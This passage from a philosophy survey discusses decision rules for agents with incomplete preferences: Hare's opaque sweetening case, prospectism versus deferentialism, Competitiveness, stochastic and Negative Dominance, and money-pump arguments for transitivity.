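Bales and colleagues say that prospectism requires you to take the bonus only when the probabilities are perfectly balanced. That is too strong for the agent in the running example. If p is the probability that A is in the sweetened box, the plain box's lead is

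(2p − 1)(k − 10) − 1.

Since k can differ from 10 by at most 5, this is negative for every completion whenever p is strictly between 40% and 60%, so prospectism requires the sweetened box throughout that range. The range would shrink to exactly 50% if k could be as large or as small as you like, as it could if you knew only how the agent ranks the four prizes. Anyone who gives an agent this rule therefore has to decide how much its completions may differ on the size of a gap, as well as on its direction.

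Deferentialism permits the plain box here whatever the probabilities, because the plain box can lead by 4 in each state.

### How large a bonus you may decline

In the original case with a fair coin, prospectism requires you to take the sweetened box however small the bonus is, as long as you prefer each prize with the bonus to the same prize without it.

Under deferentialism, you may decline a bonus that is too small to close the gap between the prizes, such as one worth 4 units of utility in the running example. On heads, the sweetened box would contain a prize worth 14, but B could be worth 15. On tails, the sweetened box could contain a prize worth as little as 9, while A is worth 10. Declining this bonus lowers your expected utility by 4 units under every completion, but you won't end up with a prize you like less than the one you passed up. A bonus of 6 closes the gap in both states,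 so deferentialism requires you to take it.

Suppose you may choose the sweetened box, the same box without its bonus, or the plain box. Both rules forbid the box without its bonus, since it is worse than the sweetened box whichever way the coin landed. Prospectism also forbids the plain box, for the same reason as before. But deferentialism still permits the plain box, even though it offers exactly the same chances of the same prizes as the box without its bonus.

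This is odd if all that matters is what you might get and how likely you are to get it. A deferentialist can answer that removing the bonus leaves you with the same prize and less money, whereas taking the plain box gets you a different prize, which you can't rank against the one you gave up.

### Hare's reasons

Hare finds powerful arguments on both sides. One argument for permitting the plain box is that if you know it would be rational to take it after seeing everything relevant, it seems strange that taking it should be irrational just because you haven't.

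Bales and colleagues compare this to the Reflection principle, on which you should defer now to the beliefs you expect to have later. That principle has well-known exceptions, such as when you expect your later self to be irrational or to have special information that others can't get. They don't think either exception applies here.

Hare's other argument on this side is that, although you don't know what the two boxes contain, you know that in either case you have no preference between their contents. If you have no preference between two things, surely you may take either.

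On the other side, Hare points out that you know of something that favours the sweetened box, the dollar, and of nothing that favours the plain one. He argues that it is irrational to do something you have no reason to do when you have a reason to do something else.

This argument also gives him an answer to the point about the contents. As Doody reports it from the 2013 book, anything you can say in favour of the plain box applies equally to the sweetened one. You know that neither box will turn out worse than the other. This gives you no reason to prefer the plain box, and it doesn't take away the reason that the dollar provides.

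Hare's remaining argument starts from the case with one box, where you clearly have to take the dollar. In both this case and the case with two boxes, one option's prospect is an even chance of A+ or B+, and the other's is an even chance of A or B. If prospects determine what you may do, a principle Hare calls Prospects Determine Permissibility, you have to take the dollar in the case with two boxes too.

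Both rules give the same verdict about one box, so that verdict can't be used to choose between them. The argument therefore depends on the principle, which a deferentialist will reject because the dollar comes with a different prize from the one you would otherwise have had when there are two boxes, but with the same prize when there is only one.

Hare tentatively favors prospectism. Bader reaches the same verdict about the boxes in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), by comparing their chances of yielding something at least as good as each prize. Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness, and they find much of deferentialism appealing. Much of their disagreement with Hare is about whether the dollar is a reason to take the sweetened box when taking it also changes which prize you get.

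## How to decide between the two rules

Most of the debate over the two rules is about general principles that imply one verdict or the other on the plain box. These principles also apply to other choices, where some of their consequences are harder to accept.

### Competitiveness

Bales and colleagues call an option competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. Their principle is:

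*Competitiveness: you may choose any competitive option.*

They restrict it to states whose probabilities don't depend on what you do. Otherwise, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that they will either die in the raid or survive it, and that either way they would rather not spend the time in a shelter.

The plain box is competitive because its prize is no worse than the sweetened box's, whichever way the coin landed. Prospectism forbids the plain box, so it violates Competitiveness.

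Deferentialism satisfies Competitiveness in any choice between two options. If one option is competitive, in each state at least one completion ranks its outcome at least as high as the other's. Deferentialism lets you use that completion in that state, so the competitive option gets at least as high an expected utility. With three options, a single completion must rank the option's outcome at least as high as the outcomes of both alternatives. Levi's phased withdrawal had no such completion, although neither alternative beat it. The problem doesn't arise for Bales and colleagues, who start from completions of the ranking of outcomes and ignore preferences over lotteries.

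They also find a stronger principle plausible:

*Strong Competitiveness: if some options are competitive and others aren't, you must choose one that is.*

Neither of Hare's rules satisfies this. Suppose two states are equally likely:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | A+ |
| Second | A | B |

Only the first option is competitive, because A is worse than A+ in state 1. But when k is 15, the second option has an expected utility of 12.5 and the first has 11, so prospectism and deferentialism both permit the second.

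Bales and colleagues treat this as a reservation about deferentialism, but Strong Competitiveness has a serious problem of its own. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) use these gambles to argue against a version of Strong Competitiveness about preferences. Each state has a probability of one third.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
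| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and you have no preference between their outcomes in the other two states, so Strong Competitiveness would require you to choose G1 over G2. For the same reason, it would require you to choose G2 over G3 and G3 over G1, which is a cycle. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* rejects Strong Competitiveness because of such cycles, and because the principle would let a tiny chance of a tiny improvement decide between otherwise incomparable options. Competitiveness only permits these choices and never requires them.

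### The case against counting the dollar separately

Hare argued that the dollar is a reason to take the sweetened box and that you have no reason to take the plain one. Bales and colleagues reply with a case where counting reasons this way goes wrong. Your house has burnt down, and a charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. You can't rank the vouchers. The charity puts them in two boxes, tossing a coin to decide which goes where, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the charity also adds a suit to each box.

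| Coin | Right-hand box | Left-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | suit voucher, suit, dollar | casual voucher, suit |
| Tails | casual voucher, dollar | suit voucher |

You vastly prefer the combination of a suit and the casual voucher to anything else, because it would give you clothes for both work and home. You should take the left-hand box, since only that box might contain both. But counting the items separately would favor the right-hand box, because both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right-hand box offers the dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons attach to whole outcomes, so in Hare's case you should compare A+ with B and B+ with A, without treating the dollar as a separate reason.

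This is a good objection to Hare's argument, but it isn't an objection to prospectism. Prospectism also evaluates whole outcomes, and it would require you to take the left-hand box if you preferred the combination strongly enough.

Bales and colleagues' other reply concerns the case with a single box, where you should clearly take the dollar however likely the box is to contain A. With two boxes, prospectism no longer requires taking the dollar if a die replaces the coin, so they doubt that the intuition about one box supports prospectism. This reply seems less damaging, since the die also changes which prize each box probably contains.

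### Options that are no worse and probably better

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody first defends prospectism against the argument from dominance. If an option's outcome is at least as good as every alternative's in every state, you may choose it. If two options both meet this condition, you are indifferent between their outcomes in every state, so nothing that matters distinguishes them. Competitiveness replaces "at least as good" with "no worse", and this reasoning then fails, because two options with a gap between their outcomes in every state may differ in many ways that matter to you.

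The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield gives a better argument. Decision theory is supposed to help you get valuable outcomes, so it shouldn't forbid an option when you know that no alternative would turn out more valuable. Doody replies that evidential decision theory, a standard version of expected utility theory, also violates this principle. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the predictor did, but evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong, but concludes that Schoenfield's principle depends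 on one particular conception of rationality.

Hare has a different conception, on which rationality means doing what you have most reason to do. It seems compatible with a weaker principle:

*If you know that no alternative is actually more valuable than an option, and you have some reason to choose that option, you may choose it.*

This doesn't permit the plain box if, as Hare says, you have no reason to choose it. But Doody constructs a case in which prospectism violates even the weaker principle. In it, you can pay 15 cents for the sweetened box, which leaves you with its prize and 85 cents. Or you can roll a die for free, and get the plain box on one face and the sweetened box with its full dollar on the other five.

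| Die | Probability | Pay | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face | 1/6 | sweetened box's prize and 85 cents | the other prize |
| Other five faces | 5/6 | sweetened box's prize and 85 cents | the same prize and $1 |

Rolling never gets you anything worse than paying would, and it has a five-in-six chance of getting you something you prefer. That gives you a reason to roll, even though prospectism requires you to pay. A five-in-six chance of a dollar is worth only about 83 cents to someone who values small sums linearly and is neutral about risk, so paying has a slightly higher expected utility under every completion.

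A prospectist can say that the guaranteed 85 cents outweighs the reason to roll, which is that rolling will probably turn out better. Doody objects that prospectism never gives such reasons any weight, because it ignores which outcomes occur in the same state, and that a reason that never has any weight is not a reason. The prospectist could accept this and deny that there is a further reason here. The calculation already includes the chances of the prizes and the money, and the fact that rolling will probably turn out better may just be another way of describing those chances.

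It is also hard to permit rolling without giving up something else. Paying offers the same prospect as the plain box plus 85 cents. Whatever is in the plain box, you would rather add a guaranteed 85 cents to it than a five-in-six chance of a dollar. The plain box plus that chance offers the same prospect as rolling. So if you are indifferent between options with the same prospect, and your preferences are transitive, you have to prefer paying to rolling.

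Doody finds a similar problem for a compromise view that forbids the plain box but permits rolling. Suppose one box comes with $2. You should prefer it to the other box with $1, and you prefer the other box with $1 to that other box with a lottery ticket that has a minute chance of winning a million. But on the compromise view, you needn't prefer the box with $2 to the box with the ticket, because the ticket might win. These preferences aren't transitive. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), Doody argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness, which counters the reply that agents with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps anyway.

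### Stochastic dominance

One can reach Hare's verdict without using completions or expected utilities. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, Bader's paper, and Francis and Gustafsson both rely on this principle:

*Stochastic dominance: prefer one gamble to another if, for every prize in either, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it gives a higher chance.*

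For the two boxes, the chances are:

| Something at least as good as | Sweetened box | Plain box |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A+ | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B+ | 1/2 | 0 |

So an agent should prefer the sweetened box. Schoenfield accused people who insist on this preference of making a fetish of expected value. Bader answers that stochastic dominance is enough to support the verdict and doesn't refer to expected value. Lederman finds this answer convincing in *Of marbles and matchsticks*.

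Lederman also accepts another philosopher's argument that the usual definition goes wrong when preferences have gaps. Suppose C is slightly better than both A and B, and D is a disaster. Compare an even chance of C or D with an even chance of A or B. Each gamble has a one-half chance of something at least as good as A, and likewise for B. Both are certain to yield something at least as good as D, but only the first has any chance of C. By the definition above, you should prefer the gamble that risks disaster, which is absurd. The corrected definition pairs equally likely parts of the two gambles. The better gamble must be at least as good in every pair and strictly better in at least one. The sweetened box still dominates, because we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B.

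An agent with gaps like these can't satisfy both stochastic dominance and Competitiveness. Francis and Gustafsson therefore try to rebut the two main arguments for Competitiveness. They state Competitiveness as a principle about preferences and call it Statewise Maximality.

Hare's argument from full information is that you should defer to your better-informed self. A counterexample is a pair of gambles on a fair coin, one giving A+ on heads and A on tails, the other A on heads and A+ on tails. You know that with full information you wouldn't be indifferent between them, but you should be indifferent now. So you can't always defer to your informed self, and anyone who uses this argument has to explain why you may defer when that self lacks a preference.

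One proposal is to defer to your informed self only about attitudes that would settle what to choose, but this still permits too much deference. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Your informed self would prefer the winning bet to not betting, yet declining both bets may be the only rational choice. A defender could instead say you should defer only when you know your informed self's whole attitude to each pair of options. You know this about the two boxes, since you would have a gap either way, but not in either counterexample. This restriction would avoid the counterexamples, but it wouldn't explain why you should defer when the attitude is a gap.

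The argument from the primacy of final outcomes is much like Schoenfield's, with preferred outcomes in place of valuable ones. Francis and Gustafsson consider making it precise by adding up how much you prefer one outcome to the other in each state, counting a state as neutral if you have no preference. But this version would also support the strict principle that led to the cycle of G1, G2 and G3.

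One proposal is to compare gambles by the respects in which their outcomes are better. Suppose you can't rank a career as a lawyer, which pays more, against one as a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The other does the reverse and adds $1 to your salary. Each gives you the same chance of the fulfilling career, so the gambles are equal in fulfilment, but the second is better in pay. Nothing you care about favours the first gamble overall, so you should prefer the second. This resembles Hare's argument about the dollar but is less exposed to the objection from the charity's boxes, because pay and fulfilment are ways in which a whole career can be better, whereas the dollar was only one item in a box.

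### An argument from comparable prizes

One argument for preferring the sweetened box to the plain one uses a third box, which has the same arrangement of prizes as the sweetened box but no bonus. You prefer the sweetened box to this third box in every state. If you are indifferent between the third box and the plain box, transitivity requires you to prefer the sweetened box to the plain one. Doody shows that anyone who permits the plain box has to reject a step in this reasoning, and that the natural one to reject is the indifference between two boxes that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. But people who accept Competitiveness already think that it matters which prizes occur in the same state, so just asserting the indifference isn't enough.

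Francis and Gustafsson try to derive it from cases that involve no gaps. They call you coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if you are indifferent between getting X on heads and Y on tails and getting the reverse. They assume that your preferences are transitive and satisfy the Sure-Thing Principle, which says that when comparing two gambles, you can ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. Their argument has three steps.

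You should be coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if one is at least as good as the other in every respect you care about. For example, an apple is better than poison in every respect, so if a coin toss decides which one you get, it shouldn't matter whether heads or tails gives you the apple.

Second, if you are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, you must be coin-flip indifferent between X and Z. They show this with four gambles over three equally likely states:

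| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Z | Y |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | Z | Y | X |
| Fourth | Z | X | Y |

The first two gambles agree in state 2 and otherwise only swap X and Y, so you are indifferent between them. For the same reason, you are indifferent between the second and third, which agree in state 3 and swap Y and Z, and between the third and fourth, which agree in state 1 and swap X and Y. By transitivity, you are indifferent between the first and fourth. These agree in state 3, so you can ignore that state, which leaves only a swap of X and Z.

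Third, let X be the apple, Y the poison and Z the orange. You are coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the poison, and between the poison and the orange, so you must be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if you can't rank them. The same reasoning applies to A and B if some prize is worse than both in every respect. You are then indifferent between the third box and the plain box, and must prefer the sweetened box.

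One might object that the first step assumes the argument's conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this step concerns only prizes you can fully compare, and that anyone who rejects it would have to give up almost all reasoning from probabilities. One might also object that if the apple and the orange are each better than poison by a definite amount, you could rank them by comparing those amounts. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the amounts need not lie on a single scale.

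Deferentialism rejects the first step. Suppose poison is worth 0 under every completion, and B is worth between 5 and 15, depending on the completion. Deferentialism lets you value B at 15 if the coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, so you may insist on getting B on heads even if someone offers you a small bonus to take it on tails instead. That is hard to defend when the only alternative to B is poison.

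### Negative Dominance

Lederman thinks you must take the sweetened box, but he finds a different problem for theories that agree. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023), he introduces this principle:

*Negative Dominance: if you prefer one gamble to another, you prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.*

The sweetened box satisfies this principle because you prefer A+ to A, even though you could never face a choice between them in the same state. The principle is therefore weaker than Competitiveness and compatible with stochastic dominance, and it is uncontroversial for complete preferences.

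Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each of them linearly and is neutral about risk, but her preferences are incomplete. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and the same is true of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these two trades she makes. On average, she gains one matchstick and one marble, so it seems she should want to play. But she doesn't prefer either result to what she has.

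Lederman's first reaction was that Mira may decline. What convinced him that there was a real puzzle is an argument that she has to play, based on two further principles. Unidimensional Expectations says that if a gamble affects only one of the two goods, Mira should value it at its average. Independence says that if you replace two gambles with mixtures that give each the same chance of being played, and otherwise lead to the same third gamble, your preference between them shouldn't change. The argument uses a four-sided die, with changes in matchsticks listed before changes in marbles:

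| Face | Die Roll | Improved Die Roll |
|---|---|---|
| One | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Two | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| Three | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Four | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true for marbles. The Die Roll is an equal mixture of those two gambles, so by Independence she is indifferent between it and what she has.
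2. The Improved Die Roll gives her four extra marbles on face two and four extra matchsticks on face four. She therefore prefers it to what she has.
3. Faces two and three of the improved game both give her four marbles, and on average they cost her two matchsticks. Faces one and four both give her four matchsticks, and on average they cost her two marbles. By Unidimensional Expectations and Independence, she can replace each pair with its average, which turns the Improved Die Roll into the Hard Game.
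4. So she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, which violates Negative Dominance.

The conflict arises only if the agent has enough gaps in its preferences, and Lederman describes the condition geometrically. There must be two options that the agent can't compare with what it has, and a point on the line between them that it can compare with what it has. Mira can't compare the trades (4, −2) and (−2, 4) with what she has, but she clearly prefers the point halfway between them, (1, 1), to making no trade. An agent that treats two goods symmetrically and has gaps over trades between them will usually meet this condition.

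One of the two ways forward Lederman considers is to keep Independence and require Mira to play. A set of utility functions can then still represent her preferences in the standard way, but she prefers a gamble for some reason other than how its prizes rank. Lederman can explain this if one of the trades is better for her but it is indeterminate which. Many people accept gaps in preferences because they think neither trade is better, and they can't use this explanation.

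The other way is to keep Negative Dominance and give up Independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with stochastic dominance and with a rule he calls Good Expectations, which values a gamble at its average if Mira can rank all its prizes against each other. If a coin toss would either give her four of each good or take away two of each, she should value it at one of each. The rule doesn't apply to the Hard Game, so she may decline that game. But anyone who accepts this theory has to reject either the first or the third step of the argument above, more plausibly the third, and Lederman has no explanation of why that step would fail. The usual objections to Independence concern people who are averse to risk, and Mira isn't averse to risk.

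Francis and Gustafsson reply in favour of the first way, with a choice between two job offers. One pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and holidays linearly, you would presumably prefer the first offer, even if you don't prefer it to either of the packages in the second. This preference violates Negative Dominance, but it doesn't seem mysterious, because the first offer is better on average in both respects you care about. That may be the explanation Lederman is looking for. Someone who thinks Mira may decline the Hard Game could still say the same about the job offers, since the two cases have the same structure.

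### What each rule costs

Prospectism requires Mira to play the Hard Game, because marbles and matchsticks both have positive value under every completion. She must play even though she knows she will end up with something she doesn't prefer to what she has now. Lederman finds this especially strange if she may keep what she has when she can choose freely among it and the two trades. But if the completions are weighted sums of the two goods, prospectism doesn't permit that, because under each completion at least one trade is better than what she has. Like Levi's phased withdrawal, keeping what she has is never the best option. Forbidding it in both cases makes prospectism more coherent, but an agent may then have to give up something it has even though it doesn't prefer any single alternative.

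Deferentialism lets Mira decline the Hard Game, but it also lets her decline gambles that involve no difficult comparison. Lederman gives the example of an even chance of gaining a hundred matchsticks or losing one, with no effect on her marbles. Suppose one matchstick and one marble are together worth 1, and the completions differ over how to divide this value between them. Mira can value a matchstick at 0.001 if she wins and 0.999 if she loses. The hundred matchsticks she could win are then worth 0.1, less than the 0.999 she could lose. Fixing the value of a matchstick would solve this, but then she could decline the same gamble with marbles.

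Any rule that satisfies Competitiveness has a related problem, even if it avoids this one. Suppose Mira must choose between these gambles:

| Coin | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | loses 4 matchsticks | loses 2 marbles |
| Tails | gains 4 matchsticks | gains 4 marbles |

The first gains her nothing on average and the second gains her one marble on average, so valuing each at its average requires her to prefer the second. But she plausibly has no preference between their outcomes if the coin lands heads, or if it lands tails, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the first. Lederman regards this as a strong new argument against the principle.

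Declined bonuses also add up. Suppose an agent with the utilities in the running example faces the two boxes a hundred times, with a fresh coin toss each time, and opens them only at the end. Deferentialism permits it to take the plain box every time. If the utilities of the prizes simply add up, the hundred sweetened boxes are better under every completion whenever the coin lands heads between 41 and 59 times, which happens about 94% of the time. An agent that always takes the plain box will therefore very likely end up with a collection it likes less than the one it declined. But if it had to make a single choice at the start between all the sweetened boxes and all the plain ones, deferentialism would require it to take the sweetened ones, because the differences between the prizes mostly cancel out while the bonuses accumulate.

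## The money-pump argument for transitivity

Several of the arguments about the two boxes assumed that your preferences are transitive, so someone who wants to permit the plain box could reject that assumption. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that they must. It claims that any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it says that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. The usual reason for considering violations of transitivity a serious fault is that a trader can money-pump an agent with intransitive preferences. This is easiest to show when the preferences form a cycle. When they don't, the argument depends on whether the preferences have gaps.

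### How foresight defeats the standard pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* uses the example of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. You can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when you can't taste a difference you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

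Let A− be cup A at a price so small that you still prefer A− to B. You also prefer C to A−, since you prefer C even to a free A. In the Standard Money Pump, you start with A, and the series of offers ends as soon as you refuse one.

| Offer | You hold | The trader offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | C | B |
| 3 | B | A− |

If you consider each offer on its own, you accept all three and end up with A−. But if you use backward induction, as the candidate in the dean's office did, you see that trading C for B would lead to A−, which you like less than C, so you make only the first trade and pay nothing.

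In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) found a way to exploit even an agent who reasons like this. The trader again makes three offers, but now he repeats any offer you refuse. You would accept whichever offer came last, since each would give you something you prefer to what you have. If you accept the first offer, you can expect to end up with A−. If you refuse it, you can expect to take C at the second offer and B at the third. You prefer A− to B, so you accept the first offer and end up paying for the cup you started with.

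But this reasoning relies on predicting what you would do after refusing the first offer, when that refusal would itself be irrational according to backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, question whether someone who has just chosen irrationally would go on to choose rationally, or should expect to. If you expect to make mistakes after refusing, the argument for accepting the first offer may fail.

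### The Upfront Money Pump

Their own pump avoids this problem. You again start with A, but accepting an offer ends the series, and refusing it brings the next offer.

| Offer | You hold | The trader offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | A | C |

The first offer just asks you to give money away. Working backwards:

1. At the third offer, you would swap A for C, because you prefer C.
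2. At the second offer, you can have B now or C later. You prefer B, so you would take it.
3. At the first offer, you can have A− now or B later. You prefer A−, so you pay.

You could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but your preferences require you to pay at the first.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument doesn't have to assume that you would stay rational after a mistake. It assumes only that you would choose rationally, and trust yourself to do so, at points you can reach without having chosen irrationally. Suppose you could rationally refuse both of the first two offers. You would then choose rationally at the third and take C. But then you should have taken B at the second, which contradicts the supposition. So if you could rationally refuse the first offer, you would take B at the second. But then you should have taken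 A− at the first, so refusing the first offer is irrational.

The loss can be large. Suppose you would always pay one cent more to get A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A, however much you were already paying. The trader can then offer you A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then C for a cent less than that, and so on round the cycle, down to C for one cent. You prefer each offer to the next, so by the same reasoning, you should accept the first of about a hundred million offers.

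### What the argument assumes

*Money-Pump Arguments* lists the premises:

- You use backward induction, at least at points you can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- If you strictly prefer one option to another, there is some small price at which you would still prefer it. (This excludes someone who escapes by never being willing to pay for anything.)
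- Whether it is rational to choose an option at a given point doesn't depend on any part of the decision tree that you can't reach from that point. This is Decision-Tree Separability.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Decision-Tree Separability implies, for example, that once you hold B, the fact that you could have kept A no longer affects what it is rational to choose. Defenders of resolute choice reject this because they think the rational choice can depend on an earlier plan.

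Some critics say that paying at the first offer isn't irrational, because you can't make your later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given your preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, since they are why you can't rely on yourself to keep A.

The argument also needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same. You might say that you prefer A− to B, but prefer B to the distinct outcome of getting A− when you could have kept A. You could then refuse the first offer. But if any difference in description made two outcomes distinct, you could explain away every cycle, and no choices would count as irrational.

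Some differences between outcomes do matter, though. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If staying home rather than mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home rather than visiting Rome, his preferences contain no cycle.

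Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. Rationality permits Maurice to care about cowardice, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. Gustafsson argues that rationality does not permit you to care in this way about whether you could have kept A. Broome's own rule distinguishes two outcomes only if rationality permits you to prefer one of them. Gustafsson rejects this rule because it would treat two outcomes as the same even if they were so unlike each other that rationality required a gap between them.

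Arif Ahmed proposes that people with cyclic preferences can avoid being pumped by following a rule he calls self-regulation. If you can, you avoid any option that could lead, through permissible choices, to an outcome you wouldn't have chosen directly from all the available outcomes. You wouldn't choose A− directly, since A is better, so you refuse the first offer. But the proof by contradiction still applies and shows that refusing is irrational. Gustafsson also describes a pump that exploits people who follow this rule. You hold a gamble on three equally likely states, and the trader offers you the same gamble at a small price. If you refuse, he waits until you know which cup you have won and then offers to swap it for one you prefer, at twice the price.

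| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble you hold | A | B | C |
| If you pay at the start | A− | B− | C− |
| If you refuse and swap later | C−− | A−− | B−− |

You would accept the swap in every state, so refusing at the start gives you the same chances of each cup as paying at the start, but at twice the price. You therefore pay at the start. Ahmed's rule doesn't prevent this, because you wouldn't have chosen either result directly over the gamble you already hold.

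### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

Now suppose you care only about taste. You are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but you still prefer three lumps to one. To keep the order of the offers the same, let A now be the cup with three lumps, B the cup with one and C the cup with two. Then A ≻ B, B ∼ C and C ∼ A, where ∼ means indifference. These preferences violate transitivity, but they don't form a cycle of strict preferences.

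The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on you now. At the third offer, you may keep A or take C. So if you refuse B at the second offer, you will end up with cup A or cup C. A is better than B, and C is not worse than B, so you refuse B. You also refuse A− at the first offer, for much the same reason.

One way to repair the argument is to break the indifferences with small sourings:

1. You prefer A to B, so you also prefer some soured version of A to B. Call it A−.
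2. You are indifferent between C and A, so you prefer C to A−. You therefore also prefer some soured version of C to A−. Call it C−.
3. You are indifferent between B and C, so you prefer B to C−.

This gives A− ≻ B ≻ C− ≻ A−, which is a cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump works again. But the repair assumes that if you are indifferent between two things, you prefer either of them to a soured version of the other. This is a special case of transitivity, so the repair assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. Someone might, for example, be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson replies that indifference that persists when one option is soured behaves like a gap, and that his pump against gaps would work against it too.

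His 2010 article, *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences*, doesn't use sourings. It replaces the three options with three lotteries, whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs:

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A | B | C |
| L2 | B | C | A |
| L3 | C | A | B |

He then applies a dominance principle, under which you should prefer one lottery to another if its prize is at least as good in every event and better in some event with a positive probability. The events must not depend on which lottery you choose. L1 gives you A instead of B in event 1, and you are indifferent between the prizes of L1 and L2 in the other two events, so you should prefer L1 to L2. You should also prefer L2 to L3, because of event 3, and L3 to L1, because of event 2. Your preferences over the lotteries form a cycle even though your preferences over the cups didn't,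 so a trader can run the Upfront Money Pump with the lotteries.

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) calls this reduction ingenious and "by no means invalid", but thinks it applies less widely than Gustafsson supposed. He accepts the dominance principle but raises two problems with applying it.

The milder problem is that the agent must assign each event a positive probability. A trader can say that a roulette wheel gives each event a one-third chance, but the agent may not believe him. If the agent is certain that event 1 won't happen, there is no longer a reason to prefer L1 to L2. The agent still prefers L2 to L3 and L3 to L1, but those two preferences don't form a cycle.

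Mongin thinks a deeper problem is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. In his example, a climber is choosing between mountains of 4,810, 4,633 and 4,061 metres without knowing how fit he will be in a year. He will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if he is moderately fit, and even then he won't be able to tell the middle one from either of the others. If the three events are his possible levels of fitness, he has a strict preference in only one of them, so lotteries on those events can't produce a cycle, which needs strict preferences in at least three events.

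One might use a roulette wheel instead, since the climber doesn't care about its colours. Mongin replies that the climber will still be uncertain of his fitness whatever the colour, so he has no definite preference between the mountains given that the wheel lands on red. This seems too strict. Mongin allows that the climber's original preferences might already be averages over his possible levels of fitness. If they are, and he learns nothing about his fitness from the wheel, those averages should be the same whichever colour comes up. Gustafsson's lotteries would then produce a cycle. The argument would still fail for agents who distrust every chance device or care how it lands, but they are a much smaller group.

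### Where gaps enter

In the running example, the agent has no preference between A+ and B or between B and A, but it prefers A+ to A. "Has no preference between" is therefore not a transitive relation. The coffee drinker shows the same pattern with three lumps, one lump and two lumps, but this agent's preferences are transitive. Transitivity only constrains options linked by a chain of weak preferences, and no weak preference links B to A or A+.

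Neither repair of the money pump works against this agent. Small sourings don't create new strict preferences, because the agent still has a preferential gap between the options. The dominance principle doesn't apply to the lotteries either, because it requires a prize that is at least as good in every event, and A isn't at least as good as B. If the agent follows prospectism, it is indifferent between the three lotteries over A+, A and B, since each has an expected utility of (21 + k)/3. The only way to get a cycle is to replace "at least as good" with "no worse" in the dominance principle, as in Strong Competitiveness from the previous section.

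The Upfront Money Pump also fails directly. Suppose the agent holds A+, and the trader offers a slightly soured A+, then A, then B. At the last offer, the agent may keep A+ or take B. It refuses A because A+ is better than A and B is not worse, and it refuses the soured A+ for the same reason. It ends up with A+ or B and has lost nothing.

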